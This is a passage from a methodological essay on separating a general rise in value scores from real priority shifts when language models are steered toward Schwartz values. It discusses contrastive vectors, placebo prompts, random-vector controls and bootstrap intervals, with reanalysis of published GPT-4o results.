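Researchers could therefore use ordinary pairs to measure the priority shift and pairs with a reversed statement to measure the general rise. The second measurement would still be ambiguous, since a model might reject "Success matters little to me" because it cares about success or because it prefers statements that affirm something. Reversed statements also tend to sound less desirable, which makes them harder to pair with equally desirable statements.

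### Varying values and style separately

Two replies can express different values equally strongly and still differ in tone. If the benevolent reply is always the warmer one, a model that has merely come to prefer warmth will keep picking it. Writing each reply in both tones solves this problem. The table shows how often three imaginary models pick the benevolent advice.

| Model | Benevolent reply warm, achievement reply curt | Benevolent reply curt, achievement reply warm |
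|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50% | 50% |
| Steered toward warmth | 80% | 20% |
| Steered toward benevolence | 80% | 80% |

The first column alone would make both steered models look benevolent.

Crossing values with style is a stronger control than centering, which subtracts an average. Centering leaves a false shift in priorities when warmth raises a judge's benevolence scores more than its scores for other values. With crossed replies, the researcher can measure the effect of warmth by changing the tone and keeping the advice the same. If warmth helps benevolent advice more than ambitious advice, the researcher can compare the two curt replies so that warmth doesn't affect the choice. However, the method controls only for the styles the researcher varies.

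*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this design on a large scale to test judge models and reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. GPT-4o wrote opposing answers to 24 questions based on real users' prompts. The answers differed on four value dimensions from the World Values Survey (traditional, secular-rational, survival and self-expression). GPT-4o then rewrote them to vary their length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Combining the 24 questions with 18 value profiles, 16 style profiles, the four style features and six kinds of pair gives 165,888 comparisons. These cover a small number of topics, so the results for any one value depend on only a few questions.

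The models had to pick the answer that a particular user would prefer. Given the user's full profile, with about 200 statements about values and four about style, even the best models were right less than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With only the relevant facts, accuracy was above 99%. The second figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes under those conditions.

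In some pairs, one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. When the prompt didn't say which mattered more, the six models favored the answer in the preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points. They still favored style when the researchers cut the profile to four statements about values and four about style, so the unequal numbers of statements in the full profile don't explain the result.

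With no user profile, the models mostly preferred longer, colder and more difficult answers, though Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred short ones. A judge's style preferences could therefore lower the score of a warm, benevolent reply as well as raise it. Choosing a preferred answer is a different task from scoring benevolence, so researchers need to test their judge on the task they give it.

EVALUESTEER also shows that neutral options are hard to avoid. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that on some topics, such as abortion, the answer meant to conflict with the user's values was only more neutral.

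### Scenarios with two defensible sides

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* tries to avoid weak alternatives from the start. Each of its 1,501 scenarios sets two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle against each other and ends with an open request for advice. The researchers instructed a language model to write a short, comparably defensible response for each side. They then used language models to check the balance, and kept only scenarios in which each side clearly expressed its intended value.

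The study scores free advice written by the steered model instead of a forced choice. A judge rates each value from 1 to 6, and the researchers compare the order of those ratings with the order of the user's own values, using only the values relevant to the scenario. A uniform rise in the ratings can't improve this match, because it leaves their order unchanged.

The average rank correlation was 0.13 for the unsteered model, Llama 3.1 8B. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt named the two relevant values that mattered most to the user and up to two values to play down. Adding a fine-tuned component for each target value raised it to 0.52. Values related to power and achievement were the hardest to raise.

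The researchers also asked 51 people to rate some of the advice, without telling the values apart by their role in the steering:

| Values | Unsteered | Steered by prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Others relevant to the scenario | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
| Irrelevant | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

This is good evidence that a prompt can raise its target values without raising all values, because human readers did the rating and also rated values that the prompt didn't target. But the effect is small, and the researchers didn't repeat this check with steering vectors or fine-tuning.

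### Costs of forcing a choice

Models often favor an option because of its position, as Llama-3-8B did in the dilemmas described earlier. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this bias from favoring either value, but answers based on position then split evenly and pull the result toward 50%. Suppose a model prefers benevolence 80% of the time when it responds to the content. If it follows position in 20% of its answers, the average over both orders is 74%. If steering raises that share to 60%, the average falls to 62%, and benevolence seems to have lost priority. Reporting how often the model picks the same value in both orders reveals the increase in position bias.

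Refusals can reverse a result. Suppose an unsteered model picks benevolence in 65 of 100 dilemmas and achievement in 35. After steering, it picks benevolence in 60, achievement in 20, and refuses the other 20. Benevolence falls from 65% to 60% of all dilemmas but rises to 75% of the answered ones. Li and colleagues kept asking until they got a valid ranking, and warn that this may make the answers less authentic. Statements such as "insult people" were especially likely to trigger the models' safety training.

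Dilemmas also present a clearer conflict between values than most conversations do. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests to chatbots, *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* found a value tension in 25% of those that asked for personal advice. That is common enough to be worth testing, but most requests for advice don't contain such a conflict. A model could also choose kindness over ambition when a question names both, yet never mention a friend's needs when the user leaves them out.

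A choice between two values doesn't measure how strong either one is in the model. Reversed statements can help on a questionnaire. For advice, the researcher can use the test described earlier, which increases what someone must give up to choose the option that serves the value.

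## Effects that steering has on all values at once

Centering, balanced items and forced choices all apply to a model's answers, after steering has changed them. With activation steering, researchers can also look for the cause of a rise in all value scores in the vector itself. If the texts used to build a benevolence vector differ from their comparison texts mainly in that they discuss values, adding the vector may push the model toward values of every kind.

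### How a vector comes to contain a shared part

A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's average activations for two sets of texts:

v = average(positive texts) − average(negative texts)

*Selective Steering* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the positive texts have the target feature and the negative texts lack it. A common version, contrastive activation addition (CAA), pairs each positive text with a negative one and records the activations at the last token (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). Han and colleagues instead averaged the activations over every token of each response.

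The negative texts determine what the subtraction removes. As a simplification, suppose the activation for a text that expresses some value has three parts: a base that all the texts share, a part g that all value-laden texts share, and a part s specific to the value.

| Negative texts | Vector for benevolence |
|---|---|
| Neutral | g + s(benevolence) |
| Equally strong expressions of achievement | s(benevolence) − s(achievement) |
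| An even mix of all the values measured | s(benevolence) − average of s over all values |

With neutral negatives, g remains in the vector for every value. A shared part can make up most of a vector. If vectors have the same length and their specific parts are unrelated, the cosine similarity between any two equals the shared part's fraction of the squared length. On those assumptions, the shared part would make up more than 90% of the squared length of Mittal and colleagues' nearly identical workplace vectors, although they interpreted that part as compliance.

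### Using an opposing value as the contrast

Some researchers already contrast one option with its rival. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) built a vector from the difference between prompts comparing objects by size and prompts comparing them by kind. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) used directions that separate choices in line with a Chinese social value from those in line with a competing value. For each Big Five trait, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) contrasted 200 sentences showing a high level of the trait with 200 showing a low level, and matched each pair for length, topic and sentence structure.

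An opposing contrast removes g only if both sets of texts express their values equally strongly. If the achievement texts express their value half as strongly as the benevolence texts, half of g stays in the benevolence vector. Adding s(benevolence) − s(achievement) also pushes achievement down directly, so a fall in achievement no longer shows that the two values conflict in the model itself. Researchers testing whether a model's values form Schwartz's circle therefore have a reason to use neutral negatives, even though this leaves g in the vectors.

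A third option is to compare each value with all the others. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses several classes of text and subtracts the average of the class averages from every activation before building a vector. If the classes were ten values, each expressed equally strongly, this would remove g without the need to choose a single opposing value.

Real datasets are often mixtures. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* contrasts a response that strongly expresses a value with one that doesn't, but takes both from scenarios where two values conflict. Many of its negative examples probably express the competing value, in which case much of g would cancel.

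### Neutral answers that argue back

Abootorabi and colleagues used neutral negatives for a dataset of 26,428 question-and-answer examples covering Schwartz's 19 narrower values plus objectivity. About 97% of the examples come from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labeled with values. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used a human-written reason for that conclusion as the positive answer. A Gemma 4 model wrote the negative answer.

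These negatives are neutral only in a limited sense, because the researchers instructed Gemma to argue against the claim in one of six ways, such as questioning its cost, describing a case where the policy backfired, or disputing the reason given for it. Any part that all 20 vectors share could therefore reflect value-laden content, but it could also reflect support for the proposal or human authorship. Length is a less likely explanation, since the human answers averaged 22 tokens and Gemma's 27. The researchers checked 100 of the generated answers by hand and judged 89 valid. Most of the invalid ones either expressed the value or differed too little from the positive answer.

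### Comparing the vectors with the circle

Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one before comparing their directions. This is within-person centering applied to vectors instead of scores. If the specific parts cancel around the circle, the average vector is exactly g, and subtracting it leaves only the specific parts.

They then computed the cosine similarity for each of the 190 pairs of values and compared it with the similarity expected if the 20 values were evenly spaced around a circle. Neighboring values would be 18° apart, so two values k steps apart should have a similarity of cos(18° × k). That is 0.95 for neighbors, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

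The researchers tested seven steering methods. Four of them (CAA, SAS, SphericalSteer and ODESteer) derive the vector from the activations of the contrasting texts. The other three (OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer) search anywhere in the activations for a change that makes the model favor the positive answers. The table shows the rank correlation between the measured and theoretical similarities. It also shows the average gain on the target value, which is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the value-expressing answer over the neutral one.

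| Method | Match with circle, Qwen3.5-9B | Target gain, Qwen3.5-9B | Match with circle, Llama 3.1 8B | Target gain, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

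On the Qwen model, OPT raised its target values about as much as SAS did, although OPT's vectors barely resemble the circle. A researcher who scored only the target value would see little difference between the two methods. Gains and resemblance to the circle are more closely linked on Llama, where the three methods that match the circle best also have by far the largest gains.

The best match, 0.51, is moderate. Even without steering, average activations for the positive answers matched the circle at 0.22 in Qwen and 0.24 in Llama. The very small p-values (below 10⁻¹³ for SAS) overstate the certainty, because they are calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, although all of them come from the same 20 vectors. The structure was weaker in instruction-tuned models, the kind that people talk to. In the tuned version of Qwen, the match fell to 0.33 for SAS and 0.24 for CAA.

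Part of the match may come from the labels. Many arguments express several values, so neighboring values can share texts, which would make their vectors similar whatever the model represents. When the researchers favored arguments with a single label, SAS fell from 0.51 to 0.31 on Qwen and CAA from 0.46 to 0.32, though about half of the arguments in that test still had several labels. Paraphrasing every question and answer left CAA at 0.46, so the wording of the texts doesn't explain its match.

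These correlations do not show how large the shared part was, because the researchers subtracted it before comparing the vectors. They steered the models with the original vectors, which still included the average. The geometry results therefore describe the specific parts, while the gains in the table come from the specific and shared parts together.

The squared length of the vectors' average would show how much they have in common. If all 20 vectors have a length of 1 and an average pairwise cosine of c, it equals (1 + 19c)/20. This is 0 for vectors evenly spaced around a circle, 0.05 for unrelated vectors and about 0.9 for vectors as similar as those of Mittal and colleagues.

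### A table of side effects

Abootorabi and colleagues collected data that would show whether steering raises all values at once. They steered toward each of the 20 values in turn and tested the model on the other 19. The results form a table with a row for each steered value and a column for each tested value, which has 380 cells without the diagonal. Each cell contains the change in how often the model chose the value-expressing answer. Because the alternative is always neutral, a vector that makes the model favor value-laden answers of any kind would raise every cell in its row.

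The researchers then applied two-way centering, which subtracts each row's average and each column's average from the cells. The column average shows how easily a tested value rises under any vector. If tradition gains 8 points under every vector, the gain is not evidence of a link between tradition and benevolence. The row average shows how much a vector raises the tested values overall. The researchers treat it as a nuisance too, because some values are "strong steers".

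For the paper's purpose, which is to find links between particular pairs of values, both subtractions make sense. But the row average is also the general rise, apart from the target's own gain. This invented example shows what disappears when a researcher subtracts it from two benevolence vectors:

| | Universalism | Security | Achievement | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A, raw change | +3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
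| Vector B, raw change | +11 | +8 | +5 | +8 |
| Either vector, after subtracting the row average | +3 | 0 | −3 | |

Vector A shifts the model's choices toward the value next to benevolence and away from the opposite value, achievement. Vector B makes the model choose more value-laden answers of all three kinds, including those for achievement. After centering, the two vectors' rows are identical. The centered table in Abootorabi and colleagues therefore shows only that opposing values scored lower than the row and column averages would predict. It doesn't show whether their raw scores fell, so it supports the paper's claim that steering a value suppresses opposing ones only in this relative sense.

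The centered results separate the two groups of methods. One of the paper's measures averages the centered cells at each distance around the circle and scores how steadily these averages fall as the distance grows, where 1 is a perfectly steady decline. On Qwen, the four methods based on activation differences scored from 0.33 to 0.83, and the other three scored from 0.08 to 0.20. On Llama, the first group scored from 0.43 to 0.99, and the second scored below zero.

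The paper concludes that the second group may rely on shortcuts, directions that produce the right answers without representing the value. The row averages would help show what kind. If they are high for OPT's vectors, the vectors may all work by making the model choose whichever answer sounds value-laden. If they are near zero, each vector works only on its own target, perhaps because of some quirk in those questions. The two cases would look alike after centering, although only the first would be a general rise across values.

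Row averages would also be more precise than single cells. The researchers sampled 200 examples for each value and set aside a tenth of them for testing, so each cell is based on about 20 questions and one changed answer moves it by 5 points. A row covers about 380 questions. The researchers don't report the row averages, but DeepRCL, which hosts the project online, has released the dataset and the code for the cross-value tests, so others could calculate them.

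### A test based on the sum of the changes

Schwartz's theory suggests what a row should look like if steering changes only priorities. Suppose the target rises by A, and a value k steps away changes by

A × cos(18° × k)

Every value then has an opposite, ten steps away, that moves by the same amount in the other direction, so the 20 changes add up to zero. If the target changes by +A, the other 19 changes add up to −A and average −A/19. For example, if the target gains 12 points, the off-target values should fall by about 0.6 points on average.

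A general rise adds some amount m to every change, including the target's. The average of all 20 changes is then m, because the circular pattern still cancels. These are the results for a target gain of 12 points:

| Average change in the other 19 values | General rise (m) | Size of the circular shift (A) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 | 12 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 11.4 |
| +4 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| +12 | 12 | 0 |

In the third row, more than a third of the target's gain is a general rise. In the last row, all of it is.

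The arithmetic is the same as for dividing any raw gain into a general rise and a priority shift, but the theory also predicts that the general rise should be zero. Only the raw scores can contradict this prediction, because centering removes any general rise. The test also needs values from around the whole circle. It works with Schwartz's ten values if they are evenly spaced, but not with just benevolence and a few of its neighbors, which should all rise together.

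A small positive average is weak evidence against a pure change of priorities. In the second row, only the target moved, and the general rise is still 0.6. The cosine pattern is also idealized, since real values aren't evenly spaced and some have less room to rise than others. Strong steering can damage a model's answers on all values, which could cancel a general rise and bring the sum back to zero. In Abootorabi and colleagues' tests of CAA on Qwen, accuracy peaked at a moderate steering strength, then declined, so researchers should run the test at several strengths.

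A clearly positive sum would show that steering did more than rearrange priorities along the circle, but not whether the additional change was in response style or in the values expressed.

### Vectors with and without a prompt

Han and colleagues built two vectors for each of the ten values. They had the model answer 26,334 real user questions twice, once without any instruction about values and once with a prompt telling it to prioritize the target value. They then sorted each set of answers by whether they expressed the value, and derived an unprompted vector (which the paper calls "intrinsic") from the first set and a prompted vector from the second.

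The negative answers, which don't express the target value, aren't necessarily neutral here either. The paper's negative example for achievement tells the user to stop tying self-worth to productivity and to practice self-compassion, which opposes achievement and expresses other values quite strongly. If a fraction q of the negative answers are as value-laden as the positive ones, the subtraction leaves (1 − q) × g in the vector, so these vectors may contain less of a shared "value-laden" part than vectors built against neutral text. The example answers also respond to different questions, one about raising a salary and the other about self-worth. Averaging over thousands of questions removes such differences when they are accidental, but not when a value is consistently linked to certain topics.

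The +1.86 and +2.44 points mentioned earlier are the average gains on the questionnaire for the unprompted and prompted vectors, or 37% and 49% of the available range. When the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered in free text, a judge recorded gains of 1.03 and 1.12 on a scale from 0 to 10, or only 10% and 11% of the range. This comparison favors the questionnaire, because the researchers chose the layer and strength of steering by their effect on it. A vector that only made the model more agreeable would also raise the questionnaire scores.

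All of these figures are raw gains on the target value. Neither the main results nor the appendix tables on steering give questionnaire scores for the nine off-target values, so the zero-sum test isn't possible. The dilemmas put values in conflict, but they can't replace these scores because the judge decided only whether the steered or the unsteered response expressed the target value more strongly. A response that expressed both conflicting values more strongly would still win.

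### The direction that prompting adds

Han and colleagues also subtracted each unprompted vector from the prompted vector for the same value. The ten differences point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476, and their average direction accounts for 48% to 68% of the variance among them. These two figures are closely related, because ten vectors of equal length with an average cosine of 0.476 have about half of their squared length along a common direction.

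The subtraction should mostly remove the shared "value-laden" part, g. If the unprompted vector is g + s and the prompted vector is g + s + p, the difference is p, which is whatever the prompt adds. The 0.476 therefore doesn't show how large g is, or whether it exists.

Han and colleagues interpret the common direction as general instruction-following. They tested it on tasks unrelated to values, with mixed results. Steering along this direction made models somewhat better at following an instruction to translate an ambiguous job title as male or female, from 40% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 46% to 52% for Llama 3.1 8B. On rules about keywords, length and formatting, Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly, from 28.5% to 30.4%, but Llama fell from 30% to 15%. The researchers suggest that the direction strengthens behavior a model is already capable of but doesn't add new skills.

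This still matters for comparing steering methods, because part of a prompted vector's larger gain may have nothing to do with the target value. A vector can also share features with an unrelated or even opposed trait just because both came from prompts. Han and colleagues compared their benevolence and power vectors with existing vectors for altruism and forgiveness, which other researchers had built with persona prompts. These are the cosine similarities:

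| Vector | Altruism | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, unprompted | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Benevolence, prompted | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Power, unprompted | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Power, prompted | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The prompted power vector points partly toward altruism, which makes little sense given what power means. Han and colleagues say the prompted vectors are more similar because of the persona prompts used to produce the altruism and forgiveness vectors.

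The study's lists of common words in the steered dilemma responses include "values" for six of the ten prompted vectors and none of the unprompted ones. The model may just be repeating the language of the prompts, though Han and colleagues instructed their judge to look at intentions and behavior instead of keywords.

The best evidence that the vectors also contain something specific comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures power-seeking and ethical violations in text-based games. These are the changes relative to the unsteered model:

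| Vector | Power-seeking | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Power, unprompted | +6.6% | +9.0% |
| Power, prompted | +11.3% | +12.3% |
| Benevolence, unprompted | −3.2% | −9.8% |
| Benevolence, prompted | −3.1% | −7.5% |

Power steering raised both measures and benevolence steering lowered them. A part shared by both vectors can't explain these opposite effects, because it would push behavior in the same direction. They also appear in the choices a model makes in a game, where warmer or more moral wording doesn't raise the score. But the comparison covers only two values, from nearly opposite sides of the circle of values, and steering could still raise all values at once in addition to these specific effects.

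## Control conditions and what to report

Researchers usually measure the effect of steering a model toward benevolence by comparing its benevolence score with the unsteered model's. But steering also gives the model extra text or changes its activations, and it may hint that answers should be about values. A control condition keeps one of these differences but leaves out the target value, which shows how much of the increase in score that difference can produce alone.

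### A placebo prompt

For steering by prompt, the most useful control would be a placebo prompt that asks for value-rich answers without naming a value. If the steering prompt asks for "a short response that aligns with benevolence", the placebo could ask for "a short response that shows what matters in life". If the benevolence score rises by 2 with the steering prompt and by 1.5 with the placebo, naming benevolence accounts for only 0.5 of the gain.

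No published study of value steering seems to have used such a prompt. The nearest example is *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents in a financial simulation keep to an assigned persona. In some runs the researchers repeated the persona text, and in the placebo runs they repeated a notice that the simulation was for research. A classifier then estimated the probability that the agents' explanations fitted the intended persona. This averaged 87.3% with the repeated persona, 62.7% with the placebo and 66.5% with neither.

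That placebo rules out an effect of extra text but not a shift toward value-laden writing, because a research notice doesn't prompt a model to write about values. The study also shows why researchers should analyze each target separately. Behavior with the repeated persona text didn't differ significantly from behavior with the placebo when averaged over all personas (p = 0.72), because the text pushed different personas in opposite directions.

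Andersen and Dichas tested their typical Nordic respondent persona alongside two personas that stressed opposing groups of moral concerns. Subtracting the Nordic persona's effect from those of the other two would remove the effect of playing any persona at all.

A good placebo differs from the steering prompt in only one respect. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes control sentences that did not meet this standard. The moral sentences used the phrase "is morally" about someone's conduct, while the controls used phrases such as "is typically" about things like the weather and had different answer words, such as "warm" and "cold". A difference in the model's response could therefore come from the phrase, the subject or the answer words. To avoid this problem, a placebo for benevolence should keep the steering prompt's length, tone and sentence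 structure.

### Steering toward every other value

Another comparison needs no new prompts. The researcher takes the gain in the benevolence score under the benevolence prompt and subtracts the average gain in that score under the prompts for the other values. If every value prompt makes the model use more moral vocabulary, or if benevolence is easy to raise, the subtraction cancels that effect. The unsteered score cancels too, so an unusual baseline can't distort the result.

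This comparison fails when one prompt is stronger than the rest. Suppose the benevolence prompt raises all ten scores by 3 and each of the other prompts raises all ten by 1. Benevolence appears to gain 2, although no prompt changed the model's priorities. Researchers therefore also need the priority shift within each condition. (Two-way centering combines the two corrections.)

Abootorabi and colleagues published a 20-by-20 table that uses this design for values. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses it for seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models. The similarity between two behaviors' vectors only modestly predicted how much steering one behavior changed the other. Researchers therefore have to measure side effects rather than infer them from the vectors alone.

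Tuning can also give the target value an unfair advantage. If researchers choose the layer and strength at which a vector best raises benevolence, they favor benevolence over every other value they test. Raj chose the settings on one set of questions and fixed them before testing on another, which limited this problem. The gains in the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945, so they weren't just a product of the questions used for tuning. Testing on new questions doesn't remove the advantage of tuning for only one value, but using the same layer and strength for all the vectors would.

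### Random vectors of equal size

With activation steering, any large change to the activations may alter a model's answers. Researchers test for this by adding random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) makes this test one of three requirements. A vector for Paris should make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, a vector for Tokyo should do the reverse, and random vectors should do neither.

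A random vector of the same length as the real one can have a smaller effect, because a model may be insensitive to most random directions. Raj therefore added two stricter controls: a vector built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and a vector matched to the real one by how much it changes the model's output on unrelated text. The real vectors had much larger effects than any of the three controls.

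None of these controls is a good test for a general rise. If a direction for "value-laden text" exists, a random vector will have almost no component along it. In a model with 4,096 activation dimensions, the typical cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Shuffling the labels mostly cancels the direction, because value-laden examples end up on both sides of the subtraction. A benevolence vector could therefore outperform all three controls even if it raised the score for every value equally.

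The average of all the value vectors would be a better control, because it consists mostly of the part they share. No published study seems to have used it as a control when steering a model. Researchers who try this should add the average without rescaling it, since lengthening it to match the benevolence vector would exaggerate the shared part.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, give another reason not to rely on random vectors. They built vectors from questions about whether behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, with A, B and C standing for the three labels. After subtracting the average effect of random vectors, they found that steering moved the models' answers toward the target label by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale.

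Reassigning the letters in five different ways reduced the movement toward the correct label to between −0.97 and 2.18, while the movement toward the letter that had originally stood for it stayed between 3.00 and 4.13. The vectors had mostly encoded the letter rather than the label's meaning. On another dataset, of everyday social judgments, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter, so researchers need to run this check on each test, including values tests with lettered options.

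### Matched length and questions that shouldn't change

Published studies match length when they build vectors. Abootorabi and colleagues, for example, kept their generated answers close to the length of the human ones. That helps keep length out of the vector, but the steered model can still write longer replies than the unsteered one. None of the steering studies described so far seems to match steered and unsteered replies for length before scoring them. Until that becomes normal, papers could at least report the average reply length in each condition.

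It takes little effort to add control questions whose answers the target value shouldn't affect. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which steers models toward honesty, includes yes-or-no questions such as whether to choose blue over red as a favorite color. If steering changes these answers, its effect is too broad. For value steering, such questions would also help detect a vector that simply makes the model say "yes" more often.

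### Four numbers for each target

The following proposed scheme combines the methods described so far and is not an established standard. For each target value, a paper would report the raw gain, the general rise, the priority shift, and the change in the target's rank among all measured values. It would report the same numbers for the placebo or the average vector.

The general rise and the priority shift should add up to the raw gain, so readers can check the arithmetic. The rank is a rougher check on the priority shift.

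Each number also needs an interval, which researchers can get by resampling the questions they asked. Suppose they ask 50 questions and collect 20 replies to each. The average change differs between questions with a standard deviation of 1, and the changes for single replies vary around their question's average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the overall change is then

√(1²/50 + 0.5²/1,000) = 0.14

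Treating the 1,000 replies as independent would give a standard error of √(1.25/1,000), or 0.035, which is a quarter of the correct value. More replies to the same 50 questions would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the choice of questions.

To resample, a program draws 50 questions at random from the original 50, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the steered and unsteered replies and scores for each question drawn, then recalculates the four numbers. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Raj also calculated intervals for behavioral changes from 10,000 resamples, keeping each steered result paired with its baseline. Gao and colleagues resampled whole groups of related questions, which is safer when several questions describe the same situation.

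These intervals apply only to the steering prompt the researchers used. Another definition of benevolence might have a different effect, so several wordings are worth testing.

### Reading the pattern

This table shows four patterns in a profile of ten values, with invented numbers.

| Pattern | Raw gain | General rise | Priority shift | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target up | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | The target gained priority | Does the judge reward tone? |
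| All up equally | 2 | 2 | 0 | No change in priorities | Does a placebo do the same? |
| Neighbors up, opposites down | 2 | 0 | 2 | Priorities moved around the circle | Do neighboring values share test items? |
| All up, but the target hits the ceiling | 0.5 | 1.85 | −1.35 | The loss of priority may be false | How many ratings were already at the maximum? |

The last row assumes that the other nine values rise by 2. The personality trait of openness could easily show this pattern, because in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) it was near its ceiling before any steering.

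### GPT-4o steered toward ten values

The appendix of *Value Portrait* gives the change in all ten values under each of its ten steering prompts. Since GPT-4o only rated fixed replies, the length of its own text can't have affected the scores.

The power prompt produced the clearest pattern. Power rose by 0.55, and its neighbors on Schwartz's circle, achievement and security, rose by 0.49 and 0.47. Universalism, directly opposite power, fell by 1.10. For the values in between, the average change declined steadily with distance from power, from 0.06 at two steps to −0.27 at three and −0.57 at four. Centering alone wouldn't produce this order, so this is good evidence of a change in priorities.

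The next table applies the proposed scheme to three targets, as far as the published data allow. The paper gives unsteered scores for three dated versions of GPT-4o, and the ranks depend slightly on which version the researchers steered.

| Target | Published change | Average change in all ten values | Priority shift | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | +0.55 | −0.12 | +0.67 | 8th or 9th | 2nd or 4th |
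| Universalism | +0.66 | +0.15 | +0.51 | 2nd to 4th | 1st |
| Benevolence | +0.11 | +0.16 | −0.05 | 1st | 2nd or 3rd |

The published scores are already centered on GPT-4o's average rating over all the items, so the second column isn't the raw gain and the third isn't the general rise. The averages in the third column aren't zero because some values have more items than others and some items count toward several values. The priority shift is still exact because the centering cancels out.

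On this measure, telling GPT-4o to value benevolence slightly lowered the priority of benevolence. The comparison with the other nine prompts looks better:

| Value | Change under its own prompt | Average change under the other nine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | +0.66 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Hedonism | +0.77 | −0.04 | 0.81 |
| Tradition | +0.70 | +0.01 | 0.69 |
| Power | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.65 |
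| Stimulation | +0.33 | −0.18 | 0.51 |
| Benevolence | +0.11 | −0.35 | 0.46 |
| Conformity | +0.38 | +0.13 | 0.25 |
| Achievement | +0.19 | −0.02 | 0.21 |
| Self-direction | +0.48 | +0.30 | 0.18 |
| Security | +0.56 | +0.39 | 0.17 |

All ten values scored higher under their own prompt than they did on average under the others. Security and self-direction had the smallest differences, even though both rose by about half a point when targeted, because they also rose under most of the other prompts. A researcher who looked only at targeted gains would rank security well above benevolence, but this comparison ranks benevolence higher.

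The benevolence prompt also widened benevolence's lead over achievement by 0.37, and the achievement prompt narrowed it by 0.26. The prompts therefore shifted the balance between these two values as intended, even though benevolence fell relative to security.

### A makeshift placebo

Data from the same paper help explain why benevolence falls and security rises under most prompts. The researchers also gave GPT-4o 25 demographic personas in the same format, such as "Your gender is male," that name no value. All 25 lowered benevolence, by an average of 0.45, and raised security, by an average of 0.33.

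Part of the rise in security probably comes from giving GPT-4o any profile at all. An assistant with no persona may lean toward kindness because of its training, and a profile may weaken that tendency. Having a profile can't explain the whole rise, since the benevolence prompt raised security by 1.08 and no persona raised it by more than 0.72. Relative to the average persona, the benevolence prompt raised benevolence by 0.56.

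The personas are an imperfect placebo because they don't ask for value-rich answers, and some, such as the religious ones, suggest particular values. All the changes also appear to be measured against the same unsteered run, so if that run happened to overstate benevolence, benevolence would seem to fall under every persona. Comparing the value prompts with each other avoids this baseline problem, which is a reason to give that comparison more weight.

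### What remains ambiguous in the GPT-4o data

The most important missing figure is the general rise in ratings, which may well not be zero but can't be calculated without the average ratings that the researchers subtracted. The paper's personality scores for the same set of replies seem to be uncentered, since GPT-4o's range from about 3.3 to 4.1 on the six-point scale. A persona with less than a high school education lowered its scores on all five traits, including neuroticism, by an average of 0.58. This shows that a prompt can change the overall level of GPT-4o's ratings, but not how much or in which direction a value prompt changes it.

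The circular pattern may also come partly from the test, because one reply can count toward several values. Of the 154 pairs of values that related to the same reply in the same direction, 95 were adjacent on the circle. If GPT-4o changes its rating of a reply shared by two values, both scores can move together even if steering affected only one of the values.

The table of steering results also lacks confidence intervals. The test's 520 replies come from only 104 user questions, with five replies to each, so researchers should resample the questions rather than individual replies. The interval for the 0.94 difference in universalism may well exclude zero, but this is much less certain for the 0.17 difference in security.

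### If users want the general rise

A developer might object that some users want a general rise. Someone deciding whether to move abroad may prefer an assistant that discusses family, independence and safety to one that only compares rents. If steering toward benevolence makes the assistant discuss all of these more, the developer may not care that its priorities stayed the same.

That is a legitimate goal, and the four numbers can serve it because the scheme reports the general rise instead of discarding it, so the developer can treat a large rise as a success. The placebo still matters, because if a prompt that names no value produces the same rise, the developer can use that prompt and avoid any other effects of steering toward benevolence.

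The developer also needs to describe the product accurately. People who choose a "more benevolent" assistant will probably expect it to give more weight to other people when values conflict, and a general rise in scores without a change in priorities doesn't provide that. It may not even change the assistant's advice about moving abroad, which the developer would have to test directly.
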